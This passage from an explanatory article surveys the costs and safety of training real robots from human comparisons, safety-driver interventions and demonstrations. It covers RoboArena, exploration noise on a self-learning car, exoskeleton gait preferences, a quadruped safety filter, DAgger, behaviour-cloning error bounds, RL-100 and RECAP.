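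For each comparison, a central server picks two policies without telling the evaluator which they are. The evaluator moves the robot if necessary, arranges some objects and writes an instruction. The first policy runs until it finishes the task or reaches a time limit. The evaluator then restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the second policy. Afterwards, the evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice in writing.

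In the 2017 method, the clips come from practice that training requires anyway, and they generally start from different situations. Each RoboArena comparison requires two rollouts just for the evaluation, with a careful reset between them. The 612 comparisons therefore took 1,224 rollouts, or about 41 hours if we assume two minutes per rollout, including resets. Atreya and colleagues also ran the other five policies on every task to check the ranking, bringing the total to 4,284 rollouts.

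A comparison provides more information about each pair of rollouts than progress scores do. In 11% of the pairs, the evaluator's preference didn't match the scores. Evaluators often gave two policies the same score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently.

How much a comparison reveals also depends on the task. If a task is so easy that both policies almost always succeed, or so hard that both almost always fail, the evaluator learns little from the two rollouts. Atreya and colleagues therefore extended the Bradley–Terry model with estimates of task difficulty. For a single type of task, and leaving ties aside, their formula is

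P(A preferred to B) = p(A) × [1 − p(B)]

where p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities that each policy can do the task. This is the same calculation as in the example with the worn fingers. The full model averages over several types of task, which it infers from the preferences, and allows a policy to be better at some types than at others. It produced more accurate rankings than the plain Bradley–Terry model.

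The ranking was already good after about 100 comparisons, but that many may not be enough to train a robot. A ranking only has to put seven policies in order, while a reward model has to score every step, including steps from policies that don't exist yet.

Before a new policy joins RoboArena's pool, a specially trained evaluator runs it on a few tasks, ready to intervene if it might damage the robot. This precaution would be hard to keep up during training, because the policy changes continually and an earlier check may no longer apply. Somebody has to be ready to intervene for as long as new versions might be dangerous.

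Atreya and colleagues designed a credit system to share the work. An evaluator who runs one comparison of other people's policies can request a comparison of their own policy. Several institutions also donate comparisons to researchers who have no robot.

### Paid operators in 2026

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboColosseum* that projects relying on students and volunteers are hard to sustain. The team hired up to 30 full-time operators to run the robots, reset the scenes and judge the results. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, they made 5,699 comparisons of ready-made systems at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. Like RoboArena, RoboColosseum ranks policies but doesn't train them.

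The fleet has more than 100 robots, or at least three per operator. This ratio can't simply replace k in the cost formula, because it counts all the robots in the fleet, not those that one person watches at once. After the project standardised its equipment and procedures, people still did the resets and judged the rollouts.

The staffing figures allow a rough upper estimate of the time per comparison. Thirty people working eight hours a day, five days a week, for six weeks would have worked 7,200 hours, or about 76 minutes per comparison. The true figure is probably well below that, because thirty was the maximum number of operators and the project also tested policies on 20 fixed tasks during the same period. But even a tenth of the estimate would be more than 100 times the four seconds it took to compare two simulated clips.

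When each comparison requires two supervised rollouts, it is worth choosing the pairs carefully. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, a method that selects more informative pairs reached about 90% agreement with the final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, while random pairing needed about 1,000. In the 2017 experiments, better selection could save only a few seconds of human time per question. With two rollouts per comparison, avoiding 500 comparisons also avoids 1,000 rollouts and their resets.

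## Unsafe exploration and the ways to limit it

A rollout can break a gripper, which adds repair costs to training, but it can also scald someone with coffee or run a car off the road. Human comparisons can't prevent harm during the rollouts being compared, because people make them afterward. If people see a robot arm slam a cup into a shelf and prefer a clip where it moves more gently, training makes another slam less likely, but the arm may slam several more cups before the comparisons change the policy.

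### Random exploration

A policy has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict, and the usual way to make it do so is to add random noise to its commands. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, did this with a real car that was learning to stay in its lane. At each step, the noise x changed according to

x(next) = x + θ(μ − x) + σε

where ε is a fresh random number, σ sets its size, and θ sets how strongly the noise returns to its average μ. Each value depends partly on the one before, so the steering wanders instead of jumping about. The settings that worked best in their simulator were θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.4, which typically shifts a command by about 0.44. Steering ran from −1 to 1, so that is a large shift. With θ = 0.1 it would be about 0.92, close to full lock.

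Kendall and colleagues had to balance the value of the noise against the comfort of the safety driver, who could take over the car. Larger noise takes the car through more kinds of situation, but small noise that returns quickly to its average is easier for the driver to anticipate. Gentler exploration may therefore need more driving to learn the same thing. The driver had to take over 34 times in 250 metres when random commands alone drove the car, compared with 11 times when a policy drove straight ahead at constant speed.

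### Errors in the reward model

Later in training, the policy's movements are less erratic, but they may be optimized for an error in the reward model. If the reward model scores a tight grip too highly, the policy can learn to crush paper cups, and it will do so far more reliably than a policy that still moves erratically.

Comparisons are especially poor at measuring how bad a rare accident is. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 5 already gives the person's choice a probability of 99.3%. Widening the gap to 50 lowers the training loss on that comparison by less than 0.01, so training barely widens it. People may always prefer a scratched table to a collapsed shelf, but the model can match all their answers without learning that the collapse is ten times worse.

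Suppose an engineer wants the average harm per rollout to stay below 20 points. Nine rollouts in ten cause 10 points of harm, and the tenth knocks down a shelf and causes 200, so the true average is 29. If a model ranks every rollout correctly but assigns only 50 points to the one that knocks down the shelf, the estimated average is 14 and the policy appears safe during training.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, found this kind of underestimate in simulation. They add that a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to have further accidents. On three navigation tasks with harm limits of 20, 35 and 40, policies trained with a standard Bradley–Terry model ended up at about 27, 42 and 51. Training the model to score unsafe rollouts well beyond the limit, instead of just past it, reduced the harm to 18.5, 34.9 and 37.5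 but also lowered task rewards somewhat. When they pushed the scores too far, the policies became overcautious.

Even a correct limit on average harm allows an occasional disaster. The method also learns from rollouts that people have labelled unsafe, so those rollouts have to happen first.

### Questions that call for odd behaviour

The 2017 method selects comparisons for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain, but it takes them from clips already recorded, so the selection adds no physical danger. The danger arises when a robot performs a new behavior for people to judge.

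Information gain is a common measure of how useful a question is. It is the uncertainty about the person's answer, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the true reward function were known. In the earlier cup example, suppose the program assigns equal probability to the plain reward function and the careful one, which penalises hard contact. Asking about the pair of gentle clips gains nothing, while asking about the pair with one hard landing gains 0.31 bits. A program that maximises information gain will therefore choose the second pair, which requires the arm to slam a cup.

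*POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a software toolbox for tuning robots with human preferences and compares two ways of choosing what to try next in a simulated test. A search for the best behaviour spent most of its trials on settings with high scores. A search for information spread its trials much more evenly, even though the researchers had restricted it to avoid the worst settings. The extra trials of lower-scoring settings can be unpleasant or unsafe when a person is wearing the robot or standing next to it. ReQueST, another method for learning rewards, produces the odd behaviour in a learned simulator instead.

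### A car that learned from its safety driver

Kendall and colleagues' 2018 experiment is an early example of reinforcement learning on a full-sized vehicle, though it used no human comparisons. They trained a 500 kg two-seater, the Renault Twizy, on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The policy's inputs were images from one roof camera and the car's speed and steering angle, and its outputs were a steering command and a target speed.

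The safety driver could take over using the steering wheel, brake, throttle or emergency stop. An episode ended when the driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The driver then took about ten seconds to return the car to the middle of the road, while the on-board computer spent about 25 seconds updating the policy.

The interventions also defined the reward. The policy earned reward for forward speed until the episode ended, so its total reward was roughly the distance the car covered before the driver stepped in. Nobody had to map the road or write a formula for good driving.

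In the best run, the car learned to drive the whole 250 metres without help after 11 episodes, or 195.5 metres of driving in 15 minutes. This version used a second network, trained on episodes of random driving, to compress the camera images. A version that worked from the raw images took 35 episodes, 298.8 metres and 37 minutes, and needed one intervention in its final test. The researchers reported only the best result for each version, so typical runs may have taken longer. They had tuned the learning algorithm in a simulator, but the policy started from scratch on the road.

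Following one lane at walking or jogging speed is a simple task, and interventions are a crude measure of driving quality. A jerky drive gets the same reward as a smooth one if the car covers the same distance, though a passenger comparing the two would easily choose between them. Interventions also become rarer as the car improves, which leaves it less to learn from. Kendall and colleagues note that a car rewarded this way might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK.

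Other drivers sometimes wanted to use the road during the experiment, so the researchers added an "undo" command that discarded the episode and restored the policy from before it. On a public road, other people are part of the task, and the command could not reverse any harm to them.

Since 2018, companies have put learned driving policies on public roads, usually with safety drivers during testing. They have trained these policies mostly on recordings of human driving and in simulation, so the cars don't start out steering at random in traffic.

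A safety driver has agreed to the risk and can brake, but a cyclist in the next lane hasn't agreed to it, can't prepare for it, and may not know that the car is learning. The safety driver also has less room to help at higher speeds. A car at 10 km/h covers 2.8 metres during a one-second reaction, while at 50 km/h it covers 13.9 metres and carries 25 times the kinetic energy. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was not learning by trial and error, but the crash shows that a safety driver may fail to prevent a death.

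### What the safeguards give up

Engineers can use software to make some actions impossible, for example by keeping an arm within a set region above its table or capping its speed. The policy then can't learn behavior outside those limits, and people can't compare examples of it. If the arm never moves faster than 20 cm a second, no clip will show a quick placement, so the reward model has to extrapolate to predict whether people would like one. The limits also don't prevent every accident, since a slow arm can still spill hot coffee on someone.

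Smoothing the commands reduces jerks, but it delays every change, including a stop. Suppose an arm moves at 50 cm a second and takes ten commands a second. If each smoothed command is 80% of the previous one plus 20% of the new one, the arm travels another 20 cm after the policy tells it to stop. An emergency stop therefore has to bypass the smoothing. Kendall and colleagues instead got smoother driving in their simulator by letting the policy choose from a continuous range of commands rather than a few fixed ones, though this made learning somewhat harder.

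Limits on force and torque (turning force) protect against hard contact. An impedance controller can impose them by making the arm behave as if a spring connected its gripper to a target position. If the spring's stiffness is 500 newtons per metre and the target is never more than 2 cm from the gripper, the arm presses with at most 10 newtons, about the weight of one kilogram. This limit would also prevent the arm from opening a tight jar. It applies only to steady pressing, so a fast-moving arm can still hit much harder.

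A program can also end a rollout early. Kendall and colleagues' 10 km/h rule did this, and in their simulator, ending episodes conservatively produced better policies. Many dangers are harder to put into a rule, so an engineer may instead train a network on earlier rollouts to predict when the robot is about to reach a situation it can't get out of. The network needs examples of such situations, and it will make mistakes.

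Suppose 20 of 1,000 rollouts would end in an accident, and the network stops 90% of those and 10% of the safe ones. It prevents 18 accidents and misses two, but it also interrupts 98 harmless rollouts. If it is most likely to stop unfamiliar behaviour, many of those 98 will be attempts at something new, which are the clips people most need to judge.

A person watching the robot can recognise dangers that nobody thought to program it to avoid, but they have to pay attention throughout, understand what the robot is about to do and react in time. Because this takes a lot of effort, researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each intervention.

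### Interventions as preferences

An operator who takes over from a robot has effectively made a comparison, preferring their own action to the robot's. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to train a Franka robot arm. When the operator takes control with a 3D mouse, the program records the operator's action as preferred and the action the policy proposed at that moment as rejected. The arm carries out only the preferred action, whereas comparing two finished rollouts requires the robot to perform the worse one as well.

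However, the comparison is partly an inference, because the operator sees where the arm is going but not each command the policy would have sent during the takeover. The method assumes that all of those commands were worse than the operator's.

The program doesn't fit a separate reward model to these preferences. It uses them to adjust the policy directly, with the penalty

β × [distance(policy's action, preferred action) − distance(policy's action, rejected action)]

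Training lowers this penalty by moving the policy's action towards the operator's and away from the rejected one. The weight β, between 0 and 1, varies with the situation. A second network, the critic, estimates how likely each action is to lead to success. The target for β is high when this estimate is higher for the operator's action than for the policy's current choice, and 0.5 when the two are equal. The policy can therefore depart from a correction once training has produced a better action. In situations where nobody intervened, training pushes β towards zero.

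The arm also learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A classifier judged success from the camera images. Before practice began, the researchers supplied some successful demonstrations.

They tested the method on three tasks. The arm had to press a bell from above without tipping it over, push a ball that was hard to steer because of friction, and move a sandbag that changed shape when gripped. They compared it with five other ways of using interventions. HG-DAgger simply copies the corrections. HIL-SERL adds them to the data for reinforcement learning, and SILRI also trains the policy to imitate them. HACO learns from interventions without a task reward, while PVP\* uses them to adjust the critic. After training, the arm worked without human help and succeeded in these shares of its attempts:

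| Method | Press bell | Push ball | Move sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| SILRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| PVP\* | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |

OHP-RL was clearly ahead only on the ball task. All the percentages are even, which would fit 50 test runs per task. If so, OHP-RL's lead over SILRI on the sandbag task is a single run.

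OHP-RL had a larger advantage in a further test on the sandbag task, where the operators only moved the arm away from danger and no longer guided it back towards a good path. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. The difference matters because a person with half a second to prevent a collision may not have time to demonstrate the correct movement.

The preferences could not replace the task reward. When Mo and colleagues removed the part of training that pursued the reward, success at pressing the bell fell from 100% to 34%. Without the preferences, however, the policy tended to go for quick contact and often moved sideways close to the bell, where it could knock the bell over.

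The operators had to intervene less often as training went on, which suggests the arm was getting into trouble less. But the researchers tracked success, interventions and episode length, and did not count collisions or measure how hard the arm hit things. Their results are therefore better evidence that interventions help a robot learn than that they keep it safe during training.

### Comparing gaits from inside an exoskeleton

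In some hardware experiments, the person who makes the comparison is also the person at risk. Atalante is an exoskeleton for people who have difficulty walking or can't walk. Its 12 motorised joints move the wearer's legs, and the wearer doesn't need crutches. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) wanted to learn which gait each wearer found most comfortable.

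Letting a policy experiment with the motors would have been reckless with a person inside the exoskeleton, so the researchers calculated a library of gaits in advance, using a method designed to produce stable walking. Their algorithm, CoSpar, only chose which gait to try next. In the main experiment, the library held 15 gaits, with steps from 8 to 18 cm long.

CoSpar estimates how much the wearer likes each gait and how uncertain that estimate is. It assumes that gaits with similar step lengths feel similar, so trying one gait also provides information about similar ones. To choose the next gait, it draws a random set of scores that fits the answers so far and picks the gait with the highest score. It therefore tries gaits that are probably good or still uncertain, and soon stops trying those the wearer clearly dislikes.

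Three able-bodied people completed 20 trials each. They decided when each trial ended, then said whether they liked it more or less than the one before. They could also ask for a longer or shorter step. Because each trial after the first was compared with the previous one, 20 trials could give 19 comparisons, whereas RoboArena needs two new rollouts for each comparison. The researchers compared only neighbouring trials because people had difficulty remembering more than two.

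After the 20 trials, each person walked with three gaits that CoSpar had rated high, middling and low, without knowing which was which. All three people ranked them in the same order as CoSpar. Random guessing would produce this result once in 216 attempts, so CoSpar had probably learned something about each person's preferences. But gaits with such different ratings were fairly easy to tell apart.

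One of the three people also tested step length with step duration, in a library of 150 gaits, and step length with step width, in a library of 90. The blind rankings matched again after 20 trials each. The researchers also measured how much energy the wearers used, but this didn't reveal which gaits they liked, because the exoskeleton did the walking.

CoSpar learns most about the gaits near a person's favourite. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) aimed to map a wearer's opinion of the whole range, so it chose gaits by information gain. This could repeatedly expose people to gaits that felt unsafe. The researchers therefore asked wearers to label each gait very bad, bad, neutral or good after every trial, in addition to making the comparison. "Very bad" meant the gait felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wanted to repeat it.

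The program uses these labels to predict which gaits to avoid. It tries a gait only if

estimated score + λ × uncertainty > threshold for "very bad"

Suppose a gait's estimated score is 0.2 below the threshold and the uncertainty is 1. With λ = 0.45, the adjusted score is 0.25 above the threshold, and the wearer may have to try the gait. With λ = −0.45, it is 0.65 below, and the program avoids the gait. In simulation, the cautious setting led to fewer bad trials and predicted opinions of the remaining gaits about as well. With people, Li and colleagues used λ = 0.45, which lets the program try uncertain gaits, and they considered an occasional bad gait tolerable.

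Three non-disabled people each completed 30 training trials and ten test trials. The program varied step length, step duration and the sideways and forward tilt of the pelvis, which gave 1,750 possible gaits. The 30 training trials covered less than 2% of them. In the test trials, most predictions were right or one category off. All three disliked gaits with the least pelvic tilt in either direction, but they disagreed about step length and duration.

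The test left out every gait that the program predicted would be very bad. This protected the wearers, but it also meant nobody checked how many acceptable gaits the program had wrongly ruled out. Li and colleagues say that firm conclusions will require trials with people whose legs are completely paralyzed. Some of these people may also have less feeling in their legs, which would make it harder for them to notice and label a harmful gait.

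### Tuning a safety filter on a walking robot

A robot can also run a safety filter, a program that checks each command and changes any that would bring the robot too close to danger. *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) used human comparisons to tune such a filter on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles.

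Their filter relies on a control barrier function, which is a formula for the robot's remaining safety margin. Call the margin h. Here it is the gap between the robot and an obstacle, adjusted for the direction the robot faces. The basic rule is

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The margin may shrink no faster than α times its current size. If α is 1 per second, the robot may close a one-metre margin at up to one metre per second and a 10 cm margin at up to 10 cm per second. When the margin is zero, the robot may not get any closer. The filter picks the command closest to the controller's original one that obeys this rule, so it has no effect when the robot is far from any obstacle.

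The rule assumes that the robot knows exactly where the obstacles are and moves exactly as commanded. Cosner and colleagues therefore added three more settings. One, φ, allows for errors in carrying out commands. The other two, a and b, allow for errors in the measured positions of obstacles. For a robot walking straight at an obstacle, the resulting speed limit works out as

speed ≤ (αh − φ − a) / (1 + b)

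Larger allowances make the robot stop further away. Settings based on worst-case errors kept a simulated robot safe but prevented it from progressing towards its goal. How much caution to give up for progress is partly a matter of judgment, so the researchers asked a person.

In each iteration, the robot tried three combinations of settings. The user compared the results and labelled each one safe or unsafe. The algorithm then chose three new combinations, with a cautious version of the rule in ROIAL. The search began in simulation, where the researchers shifted the measured positions of obstacles by 10 cm to imitate errors in perception. It then continued on the real robot until the user was satisfied, first in a laboratory and then on grass:

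| Stage | Iterations | Combinations tried | Preferred α, φ, a, b | Margin at which the robot must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 30 | 90 | 3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.015 | 0.37 m |
| Laboratory | 7 | 21 | 4, 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.25 m |
| Outdoors | 3 | 9 | 5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.02 | 0.10 m |

The last column follows from the speed limit above. The preferred settings let the robot get closer at each stage, which may reflect the user's growing confidence or the different surroundings. The final α of 5 was the highest value the search allowed, so the user might have preferred a higher one.

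Three-quarters of the trials took place in simulation, and the real robot had to try only 30 combinations. A separate controller kept the robot walking, so it never moved at random, and its forward speed could not exceed 0.3 metres a second.

Cosner and colleagues treated unsafe settings as undesirable rather than catastrophic, because every combination with positive values gives some protection. They gave up part of the mathematical guarantee for better performance. The worst-case calculation put b at 0.485, but they limited the search to values of at most 0.05. They also report minor safety violations in simulation. Such violations may be acceptable for a small robot that might bump into a box, but they would be much harder to justify for a car near a crossing.

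### A few settings or thousands of weights

The exoskeleton and quadruped experiments show that people can safely compare behaviour on real machines, and that a few dozen trials can be enough. But the machines could already walk, and engineers used the comparisons to choose among gaits they had calculated or to adjust four numbers in a filter. The POLAR toolbox, which brings these methods together, has the same limit, because an engineer must name the settings and give each one a minimum and maximum. Tucker and colleagues list further uses on two-legged robots and a powered prosthesis, where comparisons were again used to tune an existing controller or the program that generates its gaits.

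Training a network from scratch is much harder. The quadruped's four settings allowed 13,310 combinations, and neighbouring ones behaved much alike, so 120 trials were enough to find one the user liked. Two small network layers of 64 units each are connected by 4,096 weights, and no single weight means something like "keep further away", so an engineer can't set a safe limit for each one. Most random combinations of weights would also make a legged robot fall over, whereas the exoskeleton's wearers only tried gaits that engineers had designed to be stable.

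OHP-RL trained a network on a real arm, but it used a task reward, an operator ready to take over, and successful demonstrations that a person had recorded by steering the arm through the task before it began practicing.

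## Demonstrations as the alternative

When a policy trained on demonstrations first moves the robot, it already imitates movements that worked. The cup-placing arm therefore avoids the clumsiest attempts, which an untrained policy would make.

### What demonstrations still cost

The arm still moves while somebody steers it, so its motors and rubber fingers still wear down. Someone has to put the cup back after each demonstration. Steering also takes a person's full attention, so one operator can't look after seven arms at once, the way one could in the grasping project.

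Remote control is slow as well. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *RL-100* that operators move slowly and cautiously because of delays in what they see and in how the robot responds. This caution protects the robot and the objects it handles, but a policy trained on the demonstrations also learns to move slowly.

Engineers then have to test the finished policy on the robot, because a small error on the recordings doesn't guarantee success. Gao and colleagues give the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which can lead to observations that the demonstrations don't contain. Testing may take more attempts than collecting the demonstrations did. An engineer needs about 430 rollouts of each policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time.

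### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell worked out how badly a cloned policy can do on a long task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result and propose a remedy. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs between 0, if all is well, and 1, if things are as bad as they can be. The policy picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε, measured in the situations that the demonstrations contain. Then

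cost of the policy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

An error of 0.001 per step over 100 steps can add at most the equivalent of ten completely bad steps (100² × 0.001 = 10). Doubling the length of the task raises the limit to 40.

The limit grows with the square of T because a longer task gives the policy more chances to make a mistake and leaves more steps that can go wrong after each one. Suppose the arm tips the cup at step 20. No demonstration shows a tipped cup, so the policy hasn't learned what to do next and may do badly for the remaining 80 steps. If every first mistake ruined the rest of the task, 9.5% of rollouts would contain one, and the average across all rollouts would be 4.9 bad steps. That is about half the limit, but it nearly quadruples, to 18.8, when the task is twice as long.

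Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. A person first demonstrates the task, and a computer trains a policy on the recordings. The policy then runs, and the person supplies the action they would have taken in each situation it reaches. The computer adds these answers to the dataset and trains the next policy on all of it. After several rounds, the dataset includes examples of tipped cups and how to straighten them.

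This changes the limit. If ε now measures mistakes in the situations that the policy itself gets into, the extra cost is at most

uTε

The recovery constant u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. For the same error and task length, the limit is 0.1u. If the demonstrator can always straighten the cup and a wrong action adds at most three bad steps, u is 3 and the limit is 0.3. But if one wrong action can shatter the cup, u may be 100, and the limit is 10 again. DAgger's full guarantee also adds a term that doesn't grow with T, and it requires more rounds as u and T increase.

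The two limits also use values of ε measured in different situations. A policy that errs once in 1,000 steps in the tidy situations of the demonstrations may err more often in the untidy ones it creates, so DAgger may need many more answers to reach the same error rate.

### The rollouts that DAgger brings back

DAgger needs a partly trained policy to act in every round after the first. The early policies make the most mistakes, so Ross and colleagues let the demonstrator choose some of the actions while the policy is still poor. They tested the method on two video games, using a human demonstrator for a kart race and a planning program for Super Mario Bros. Mistakes in these games do no damage, but a real robot arm would have to make mistakes such as tipping over cups to collect the same kind of data.

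Showing the correct action is also harder on a robot. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) explains that if control keeps switching between the policy and the person, the robot may start to oscillate, which makes it difficult to correct. HG-DAgger avoids the constant switching by letting the person decide when to take over. Wan and colleagues report that HG-DAgger's developers used it in both simulated and real driving.

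These takeovers also act as a safeguard, but someone has to watch every rollout. ThriftyDAgger, another method in Wan and colleagues' survey, reduces this supervision by calling a person only when the situation is unfamiliar or failure seems likely, within a fixed budget of interventions. The policy still moves the robot, so the method has to detect trouble early enough for the person to respond.

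### When the penalty for long tasks disappears

Later work showed that behaviour cloning can do much better than the classical limit suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how many demonstrations a policy needs to reach a given performance. Let n be the number of demonstrations and P the number of different policies that the network could represent. Leaving out constants, the older analysis limits the extra cost to

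T² log(P) / n

while Foster and colleagues prove a limit of

T log(P) / n

If log(P)/n is 0.001 and the task has 100 steps, the limit falls from 10 to 0.1. The robot needs no rollouts during training.

The older analysis starts from an average error per step, which doesn't show how the errors are spread across rollouts. One error in 1,000 steps could mean that one 100-step rollout in ten contains a single error, or that one in 1,000 is wrong at every step. Foster and colleagues instead limit how much the policy's whole rollouts can differ from the demonstrator's. If few rollouts contain any mistake, mistakes can compound only in those few.

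The result requires training with the logarithmic penalty, the same kind that the 2017 method applies to comparisons. One network has to handle every step, because with separate policies for separate steps the limit grows with the square of T again. The network must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy, and the demonstrator must always do the same thing in the same situation. If the total reward also stays fixed, for example at 1 for placing a cup, however long that takes, the limit doesn't grow with task length.

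Human operators are rarely that consistent. One may grip the cup by its handle and another by its rim, and the same person may do both on different days. Foster and colleagues show that when the demonstrator varies in this way and there is a reward at every step, a dependence on the square of T can be unavoidable, although a condition similar to DAgger's recovery constant can remove it.

They also prove that, without further assumptions, DAgger and similar methods can't improve on behaviour cloning trained this way. The result concerns the worst case across many possible problems, but they expect asking a demonstrator for corrections to help in practice.

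In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't widen the gap between the cloned policy and its demonstrator. But each demonstrator was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the tests provide little evidence about tired or inconsistent human demonstrators.

### Continuous commands

Foster and colleagues' guarantee also requires the policy's actions to exactly match the demonstrator's most of the time, which is possible when an action is one of 18 joystick moves. But a motor command is a number such as 0.4137, and even an output of 0.4138 does not match it, so a cloned robot policy counts as wrong at nearly every step.

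Engineers therefore measure how far apart the two commands are, but a small difference can lead to a large error over many steps. If each step enlarges an error in the gripper's position by 5%, a one-millimetre error grows to 13 centimetres after 100 steps. If each step instead shrinks the existing error by 5%, the total stays within two centimetres, even when every step adds a new one-millimetre error.

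*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially even when the machine's physics and the demonstrator's control both make disturbances die out. The demonstrations may not show which of two responses would steady this particular machine, so the policy may learn the one that destabilizes it. The proof covers every method that learns only from demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as the policy is smooth and always gives the same command in the same situation. If the machine itself is unstable, no type of policy avoids the problem in the worst case.

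Common techniques in robot learning may help because they break the assumptions of this proof. With action chunking, the policy chooses a short sequence of commands at a time, which leaves fewer decisions in which errors can compound, as *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains. A 100-step task split into chunks of eight needs 13 decisions, but the arm can't react if the cup slips during a chunk. Diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a command through repeated corrections, also did better than plain behaviour cloning in Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations.

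More varied data can solve the problem for ordinary behaviour cloning too. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning works well if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator's control steadies the machine. To record examples of recovery, an operator could start some demonstrations with the cup already tilted, or a program could add noise to the operator's commands. Both bring back a little of the exploration that demonstrations otherwise avoid, though with a person in control. *PGDG* (2026) describes a way to generate such recoveries from a single demonstration and check them against physics before training.

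The proofs concern worst cases, and many cloned policies work well. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous commands, but its errors didn't build up. Gao and colleagues cite robomimic, a study that compared six offline algorithms on five simulated and three real tasks. They note that human demonstrations solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the comparison could not.

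### RL-100: demonstrations followed by practice

Many developers now start with demonstrations and then let the robot practise. In RL-100, Lei and colleagues did this on real arms for eight tasks, such as pouring, folding towels, unscrewing a nut and placing oranges in a juicer. They recorded how much robot time each stage took, so their results help show how much practice the robots still needed after the demonstrations.

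The method has three stages. In the first, people steer the robot, and a computer trains a diffusion policy on the recordings. In the second, which lasts several rounds, the robot runs the latest policy, adds its attempts to the dataset and waits while the computer trains a better one. Lei and colleagues call this stage "iterative offline" learning, but the robot has to produce new rollouts between rounds. In the last stage, the robot practises on-policy to remove the remaining failures.

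| Stage | Attempts | Hours | Average per attempt | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1,004 | 15.5 | 56 seconds | 67.8% |
| Practice in rounds | 4,573 | 54.6 | 43 seconds | 91.8% |
| On-policy practice | 3,223 | 42.5 | 47 seconds | 100% |

The attempts and hours are sums over the eight tasks. Lei and colleagues report lower totals (12.5, 45.3 and 39.5 hours) because they leave out box folding, although they describe the totals as covering all eight tasks. With those totals, an average rollout took 41 seconds in the second stage and 47 in the third. The 67.8% comes from DP3, a baseline policy that Lei and colleagues trained by imitation.

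The robots therefore practised more than six hours for every hour of demonstrations. At the rates assumed earlier, $10 an hour for a robot and $20 for a person, the demonstrations would cost $465 and the practice $2,913, before any repairs.

Practice helped most on the harder tasks. Imitation alone succeeded in 48% of attempts at both pouring and box folding, and practice in rounds raised the success rate to 92% for pouring and 96% for box folding. Across all the tasks, practice in rounds added 24 percentage points in 54.6 hours, while on-policy practice added eight in 42.5 hours. Lei and colleagues found on-policy practice the most demanding stage to run because of its tuning, resets and approvals.

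The final figure comes from 50 or more attempts per task. Fifty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%, so "100%" doesn't mean the robot can't fail. The results also don't show what another 97 hours of demonstrations would have achieved.

RL-100 learned from rewards, not comparisons. On seven of the tasks, a person pressed a key when the robot succeeded, and on the eighth, a formula scored the robot's progress. The hours therefore show how much rollout time a robot may need even with good demonstrations and a usable reward. Training from comparisons would add the time people spend comparing rollouts.

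### RECAP: practice after thousands of hours of demonstrations

The robotics company Physical Intelligence started from far more recordings. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's method, RECAP, for training a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. They then gave it demonstrations of a particular task and let it practise.

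During practice, people label each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator watches some attempts and takes over when necessary. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If an action brings the robot closer to success than this network predicted, a program labels it "positive", and otherwise "negative". All the operator's corrections are labeled "positive". The model trains on both kinds of action, with the label as an extra input. When the model runs, the researchers set the label to "positive".

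This lets the model learn from its failures without copying them. On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. So the model still needed practice, even after tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

The robots practised folding T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts, which increased successes per hour by 50%. For box assembly, each of the two rounds took 600 attempts without interventions and 360 with them. Performance fell after the first round but was double its starting level after the second. If none of these 1,920 attempts ran past the ten-minute limit for success, they took at most 320 hours.

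Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections alone would have been enough, although DAgger's theory suggests they could be. Taking over disrupts the robot's movement, and even expert operators correct inconsistently and can do little about the robot's overall speed. The company used corrections mainly for large mistakes and left the robot to refine the finer points through practice. People still had to label attempts, step in and reset the scene.

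### AutoSERL: practice from one demonstration

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoSERL, a method that uses only one demonstration, both as training data and to guide the robot's practice.

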